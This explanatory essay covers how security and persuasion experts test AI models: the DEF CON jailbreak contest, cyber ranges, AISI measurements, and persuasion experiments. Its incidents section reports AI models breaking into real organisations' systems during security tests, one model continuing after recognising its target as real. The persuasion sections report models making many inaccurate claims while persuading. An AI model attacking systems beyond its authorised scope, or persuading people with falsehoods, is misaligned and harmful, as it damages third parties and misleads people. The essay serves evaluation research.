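Many security specialists think like attackers for a living, which clinicians who test a model seldom have to do. Companies pay these specialists to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Their knowledge of the subject largely overlaps with knowledge of how attackers operate, whereas a virologist can know a great deal about viruses and very little about terrorists. Many can also write code to connect a model to tools or send it thousands of requests automatically, which few doctors could do, but neither this skill nor their security experience teaches them how to get the best work out of a model.

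Security testers have one advantage over biologists, because software can often check the result, such as whether a model retrieved a hidden file. A model can also attack a simulated network from start to finish without harming anyone, as long as the network has no connection to the outside world. Testers therefore don't have to rely, as RAND did, on adjudicators' opinions of a written plan. The specialists' judgement matters mostly earlier, when they design the test.

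### The public contest at DEF CON

The best-known early event where hackers tested language models made little use of the hackers' knowledge of networks. In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence invited hackers and the general public at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas to make chatbots misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, reports 2,244 participants. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post, describes it as the first public red-teaming event of its kind.

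Contestants in the Generative AI Red Team Challenge at DEFCON31 had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the format as "jeopardy-style", which in hacking competitions means that contestants choose tasks from a board. One task was to make a model claim to be a licensed therapist, financial consultant or legal adviser, according to the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Other tasks concerned political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims that the model was sentient.

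Experience breaking into networks is little help in persuading a chatbot to pose as a therapist. Persistence and a sense of how models respond probably mattered more. The participants included 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Participants had less than two and a half minutes for each task, which left little time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaved.

The organisers published their report the following year. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses. Here’s what they found*, one of the report's key findings was that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. CyberScoop, a trade publication, wrote that the contest had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. These findings can both be true, because participants sent so many messages that even a 1% failure rate would have produced about 1,650 failures.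 Neither finding distinguishes the hackers from the students, so neither shows how much success depended on skill.

DEF CON's 2024 contest was closer to security specialists' normal work than its 2023 contest. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants in 2024 documented and reported flaws in a single model, while those in 2023 looked for one-off prompts that would make several models misbehave. The 2024 participants all used Inspect, AISI's evaluation software.

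### Writing challenges and building networks

Developers and government institutes now mostly want specialists to test whether a model can attack computers. The simplest test specialists write is a capture-the-flag challenge. The specialist hides secret text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and anyone who finds the weakness can retrieve it. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete any expert-level challenges before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

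A real attack may take dozens of steps on many computers. Irregular, a security company that tests models for the large developers, argues in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. The company concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but they seem more likely to overestimate it, since a model that passes each task separately but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its score suggests. Either way, the argument is a good reason to test whole attacks.

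Cybersecurity specialists build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of connected computers, to test models. SpecterOps, a company whose consultants break into clients' networks with permission, sells them. It bases its scenarios on attacks that have worked for its consultants in real companies, which its *Cyber Ranges for AI* calls the firm's "greatest hits". Each range has at least one route to the end that the designers know about. If the task were impossible, a model's failure would not be evidence of limited ability.

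The same sales page claims that current models struggle with the long-term reasoning that large company networks demand. AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for its research on multi-step attacks, and models have since completed both ranges. So the claim looks out of date, at least for networks the size of those ranges.

Specialists also judge whether a scenario resembles anything an attacker would do. Irregular built one in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access data they aren't authorized to see. The firm chose it because its analysts and partners considered this an important real-world risk. Irregular structures such scenarios with attack trees, which are diagrams of what must be true for each step to succeed. It also scores the difficulty of whole operations, which can take an expert weeks or months to carry out, according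 to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. A language-model specialist could run these tests but would have trouble noticing that a scenario assumed something no real company would allow.

### Measuring a model against human working time

Security specialists also supply the time a person needs for a task, a kind of human baseline that the biology tests lacked. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI assigns a human expert's completion time to each task in a set of self-contained security problems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest.

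AISI then runs a model on all the tasks and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, so the model should complete four out of five similar tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. The link between task length and success also holds only on average, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

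In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

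Mistakes in the human times affect these two measures differently. Suppose that the experts had overestimated every task by the same factor *k*. Each model's horizon *h* would be *k* times too long, but the growth from one model to the next would be correct, because the error cancels out:

(k × h₂) / (k × h₁) = h₂ / h₁

The trend would be wrong only if the experts had misjudged long tasks to a different degree than short ones. That is a real possibility because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for them. Specialists also have less experience to draw on when they estimate long tasks, since few have done the same 12-hour task twice, whereas they can have done hundreds of similar 20-minute tasks.

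The newest models have also begun to reach the test's upper limit. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI cannot tell how much longer a task must be before the model starts to fail. To extend the test, AISI will need some specialists to write longer tasks and others to spend days doing them.

### The 32-step network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. In its account of the Mythos Preview results, AISI does not explain the estimate and refers readers to a longer paper for the range's design. The estimate depends on the method used. Adding up the times for the 32 steps would leave out the hours people lose in dead ends, and a consultant who had built the network would finish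 far sooner than one who had never seen it.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to compare versions closely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap of at least three successes in either direction about a quarter of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the later version had improved. The earlier version never completed it, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so readers could not tell from the name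 which one a result described.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has given it a way in. It claims no more than that because its test ranges have no defenders who respond to an intrusion and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Security specialists who attack a client's network spend much of their effort avoiding detection, which earns no credit in The Last Ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI plans to build ranges that have them.

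RAND also noticed that one model used the progress another model had already made in the same system, which saved time and money. If real victims only partly repair their systems after an attack, later attackers may have an easier job than tests on newly built networks suggest.

### Testing the same model with a larger budget

Researchers can check whether a low score reflects the model or the way people tested it by rerunning the same model on the same tasks under better conditions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Two of the benchmarks, a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones, were AISI's.

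McFadyen and colleagues varied mostly simple conditions. A model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many it may use on a task. The team raised this limit to 50 million tokens for each challenge and 100 million for The Last Ones. When the record of a model's work became too long for it to process, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Models could also submit an answer, be told it was wrong and try again. In the security tests, the feedback showed only whether the model had succeeded, not how close it had come.

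The larger limits substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models generally scored higher with them. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual practice of allowing one attempt on a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Their own figures may still be too low because they used general methods that were not adapted to each benchmark. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens.

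AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A tester who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens might reasonably have reported that the sixth task was too hard for GPT-5.5.

These comparisons cover automated tests, so they cannot show that security professionals who tried earlier models by hand underestimated them. Those who found GPT-4 poor at building attacks, for example, may have been right. But someone who questions a model in a chat window for an afternoon uses a tiny fraction of 100 million tokens, and the GPT-5.5 result shows that too few tokens can make a model look much less capable than it is. Researchers could test this directly by taking tasks that a model failed when a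 professional tried it by hand, giving the same version better tools and far more tokens, and counting how many it then completed.

Experience with using AI models may come to matter less in cybersecurity. RAND notes that Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work on a user's computer, can write and run attack scripts on request. Some people without technical training may still find it daunting to install, but RAND expects this to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. A professional who has never studied prompting can use the program, since it breaks the work into steps and corrects many of its own mistakes, but would still have to decide how long to let it run.

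### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during security tests that Irregular had set up. Irregular, which was founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, often has only two or three days to test a model. In one scenario, the fictional company that the models had to attack shared its name with a real website. The models also had a working internet connection, although Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the tests to be isolated and their models had instructions saying so.

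Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had got into the systems of three organisations. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says either company could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. One model carried on after identifying its target as real, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

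OpenAI (2026) described the cause as a misconfiguration of the testing environment. Meta's statement blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google said that a bug in the environment had given its model access (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). Its incidents happened in May, but Google thought they did not warrant public disclosure because the companies had not been harmed (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

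Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that internet access was unintentional. It attributes the choice of name to "human oversight", saying that staff had checked the name but missed the real website, which was not widely known. Fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs are full of suspicious activity because the models are meant to attack something. Irregular also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding.

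Other security specialists criticized Irregular. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the firm had given three different explanations for the clash of names and that only one could be the real cause. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that monitoring such tests was essentially Irregular's job. Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that testers probably needed new best practices. Neither they nor the developers blamed unfamiliarity with language models.

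AISI had a separate incident in July, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. It named the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this omission as a possible cause of 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another developer. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, and told The Record that its investigation had found no harm.

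A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This makes the tests safer but less realistic because, as Irregular points out, real attackers use the internet. A model that scores poorly without a connection might do better with one, so specialists will have to account for the restriction when they read the new scores.

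## Persuasion researchers, debaters and canvassers

Software can check whether a model has broken into a computer, but to find out whether a model has changed someone's mind, researchers have to ask the person and then estimate what they would have thought without the conversation. Social scientists already do this in studies of political campaigns and fundraising, and OpenAI listed persuasion among the fields it wanted in its network. AISI and several universities have run the most thoroughly documented experiments on AI persuasion.

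### How to measure a changed mind

Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, randomly assign them either to talk with a persuader or to a control condition, such as a chat about something harmless, and then ask again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the persuasion. The control group is necessary because answers also change for other reasons, such as people thinking the question over or answering a little differently the second time.

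Suppose 200 people rate the statement "The town should close its high street to cars" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). Half then chat with a model that argues for the closure, and half chat with one about gardening. Both groups start with an average of 48. Afterwards the first group averages 60 and the second 51:

effect = 60 − 51 = 9 percentage points

Anyone who looked only at the first group would credit the model with all 12 points, including the 3 that would have occurred without it. The 9-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. The model may have moved everyone by 9 points, or moved 15 people in 100 by 60 points and the other 85 not at all.

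People can report a new opinion on a survey slider without giving anything up, so some researchers also measure behaviour, such as donating money. They may contact people again weeks or months later, because a campaign gains little if the change of mind doesn't outlast the survey.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 positions on political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and attitudes shifted by an average of 9.4 points across the versions of the experiment. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

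Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of several changes separately:

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same software, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to give facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
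| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o came out about seven months apart. The researchers attribute the 3.5 points to differences in later training, because they believe the two versions are the same size. This assumption is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size.

The team built the reply-picking software by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's view. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the software sent the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore get considerable persuasive power from a free model. Training models instead to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations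 made no measurable difference.

A social scientist with no machine-learning training could have designed the survey but not this software. According to the July 2025 preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt worked on both the experimental design and the model training. The study is therefore better evidence of what people with both kinds of knowledge can do than of what persuasion experts can do alone.

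### Persuasion theory and the plain instruction

In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts. Several described techniques that social scientists had studied in human persuaders, such as deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out someone's views at length before offering any argument, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Other prompts called for storytelling, evidence that similar people agreed, or rhetoric from parliamentary debates, and one let the model choose among all the strategies. The information prompt instructed the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, and the basic prompt instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible.

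The information prompt did best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. The prompts that used experts' advice on deep canvassing and moral reframing were, on average, significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

A persuasion expert who was new to language models might well have chosen deep canvassing, which has changed attitudes in doorstep experiments, and underestimated how persuasive the model could be. A language-model specialist who knew nothing about persuasion might have typed something like the basic prompt and also underestimated it, by about two points. It took an experiment to show which instruction worked best with the model.

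The information prompt also comes from persuasion research. Some researchers think people reason mainly to defend the views of their own group, so facts do little to change their minds. Others have found that new information shifts most people's views in the direction it supports, whatever they believed before. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results support the second view, "at least as implemented by current AI". The qualification is necessary because a model may be bad at deep canvassing, or an average of seven turns may be too few for it to work. Neither would show that the technique fails when a person uses it.

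Language models seem well suited to persuading with facts because they can produce many of them quickly. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the extra claims were wrong. Fact-checking software rated 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model had the information prompt, and 78 per cent when it had a different prompt. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, but that 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

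The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive, and the concern about its influence would remain.

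Two professional fact-checkers also helped to test the fact-checking software by rating the claims in 198 messages. Their average scores agreed closely with the software's (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement). However, all the messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the software may have been less reliable on models that make different mistakes.

### Debaters and canvassers as the human baseline

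In the Science study, persuasion experts designed the test, and no human persuader competed with the models. A mistake in the design can distort every comparison. Experts who instead serve as a human baseline need to be good at persuading people, but they don't need to understand the experiment or the model. If they are weak or badly prepared, the model looks better than it should.

An earlier comparison, *This House Debates AI*, tested Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2 per cent and ranked sixth of the 21 participants by average score. But the raters judged who had argued better, and people can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

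Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, instead measured whether people changed their minds. They posted the paper as a preprint, before peer review, in June 2026. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a model.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten British policy questions to argue, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. The researchers gave them three weeks' notice, paid them £30 an hour for about eight hours of preparation and let them practise on about five people. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best could win £1,000.

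The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and saw the questions a week ahead, but got no paid preparation and no practice. For comparison, the team also recruited ordinary online workers and the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The team gave the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the information strategy that had worked best in the Science study.

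These are the results in the June version, in percentage points:

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in attitudes | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate calculation, which put the debaters 6.0 points behind before coaching.)

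The AI's advantage over every group is well beyond chance, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The table doesn't reliably show whether debaters persuade better than canvassers, because the two groups prepared very differently and the debaters had picked the questions.

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50 per cent more checkable claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.5), which may have been chance.

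The debaters probably knew what to copy from the AI but couldn't type fast enough to do it. Before coaching, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as little, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters, who had prepared for about 16 hours.

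The coaching made the debaters somewhat familiar with the model as an opponent, but none of them could use it as an assistant. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. The experiments therefore didn't measure how much a model would help a professional persuader, who might know which of its 37 claims to leave out.

### The donation experiment

A model that changes people's opinions may not change what they do. Earlier research had found that the two effects could be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6.

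AppcoUK provided the 18 canvassers, a team that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, so fundraising was a much better test of their skills than arguing about pensions. Claude was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The abstract describes Claude as nearly three times as effective. A revised version from November 2026 gives increases of 21.3 and 6.6 pence, which makes Claude more than three times as effective.

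The ratio is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the canvassers' effect in the June version runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any answer. The difference between Claude and the canvassers, 10.8 pence, is better established, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1.

The people who talked to Claude also gave it higher ratings for empathy and enjoyment than the canvassers received. They rated it higher for several techniques that its instructions had not mentioned, such as getting them to plan when and how to act. Information may therefore explain less of the AI's success here than it did in the political conversations.

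Outsiders can check the statistics using the published data and code, but they can read only 24 of the conversations. AISI policy prevents the team from sharing the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. The reply-picking software in the Science study makes this fear seem reasonable.

### Would it work outside a survey?

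The study is open to the objection that its participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and that the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. The researchers cite work that found Prolific's data better than that of other recruitment sites. Random assignment is a better answer, because it assigned similar groups of people to the humans and the models. The AI's advantage was also statistically significant in 46 of the 49 subgroups the team examined.

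Both papers acknowledge that such long, concentrated conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a study, and this limitation is harder to dismiss. Participants in the Science study could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the conversations engaged them. But these people had already agreed to discuss politics for money. AISI also says there is little evidence so far of anyone using these systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

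The AI's advantage over human experts also depends on how much of its replies people read. Many people reading a 294-word reply on a phone at a bus stop would stop after two sentences, and the experiment with shorter AI messages suggests that most of that advantage would then disappear.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the team invited participants to a follow-up survey, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The attitude changes had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations when they offered people another £1. They suggest testing whether repeated conversations would make the effects last, which seems the right question for products that people use every day.

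Using text chat put the experts at a disadvantage, because canvassers normally talk to people face to face. The researchers reply that, in other studies, video persuaded people only slightly better than text, and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding is about in-person canvassing, and the researchers accept that someone the audience knows and trusts might do better than their canvassers did.

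The rules about typing seem a more serious problem. Human persuaders could not start writing while they waited for a reply, and because pasting was banned, debaters who had researched a question for hours had to retype every fact. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down. Since the AI's advantage came largely from speed, a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap. The revised paper's new title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, narrows the claim slightly by limiting it to written conversation.

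### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It defined a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protections. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants.

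In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study of this kind. It randomly assigned people to material without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without such instructions, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The third group can show whether a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. This is a useful addition to the two Hackenburg studies, where every persuading model was told to persuade.

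Google DeepMind still called the new level exploratory at that point. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

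"Substantially" and "high-stakes" are hard to turn into a test score, so applying them takes judgement. An AI that shifts people's views on the monarchy by 13 points in a paid survey may or may not be dangerous in an election. Persuasion researchers could help a developer decide how large a shift should count, how long it must last and which decisions to study.

The models tested in the two Hackenburg studies were already public when the papers appeared, so the papers came too late to affect their release. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which tests some models before release, so developers may hear about findings privately before publication. But follow-up surveys take months, and SecureBio had four days to produce its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably too little time even to recruit a debating team.

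A developer wouldn't have to recruit debaters for every model. It could run a new model on the same ten questions, with a fresh control group, and compare the shift in opinion with the debaters' 8.3 points. This would need only online participants and could be fairly quick. The comparison would become less reliable as public opinion changed, though, since one question is whether Britain should back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory.
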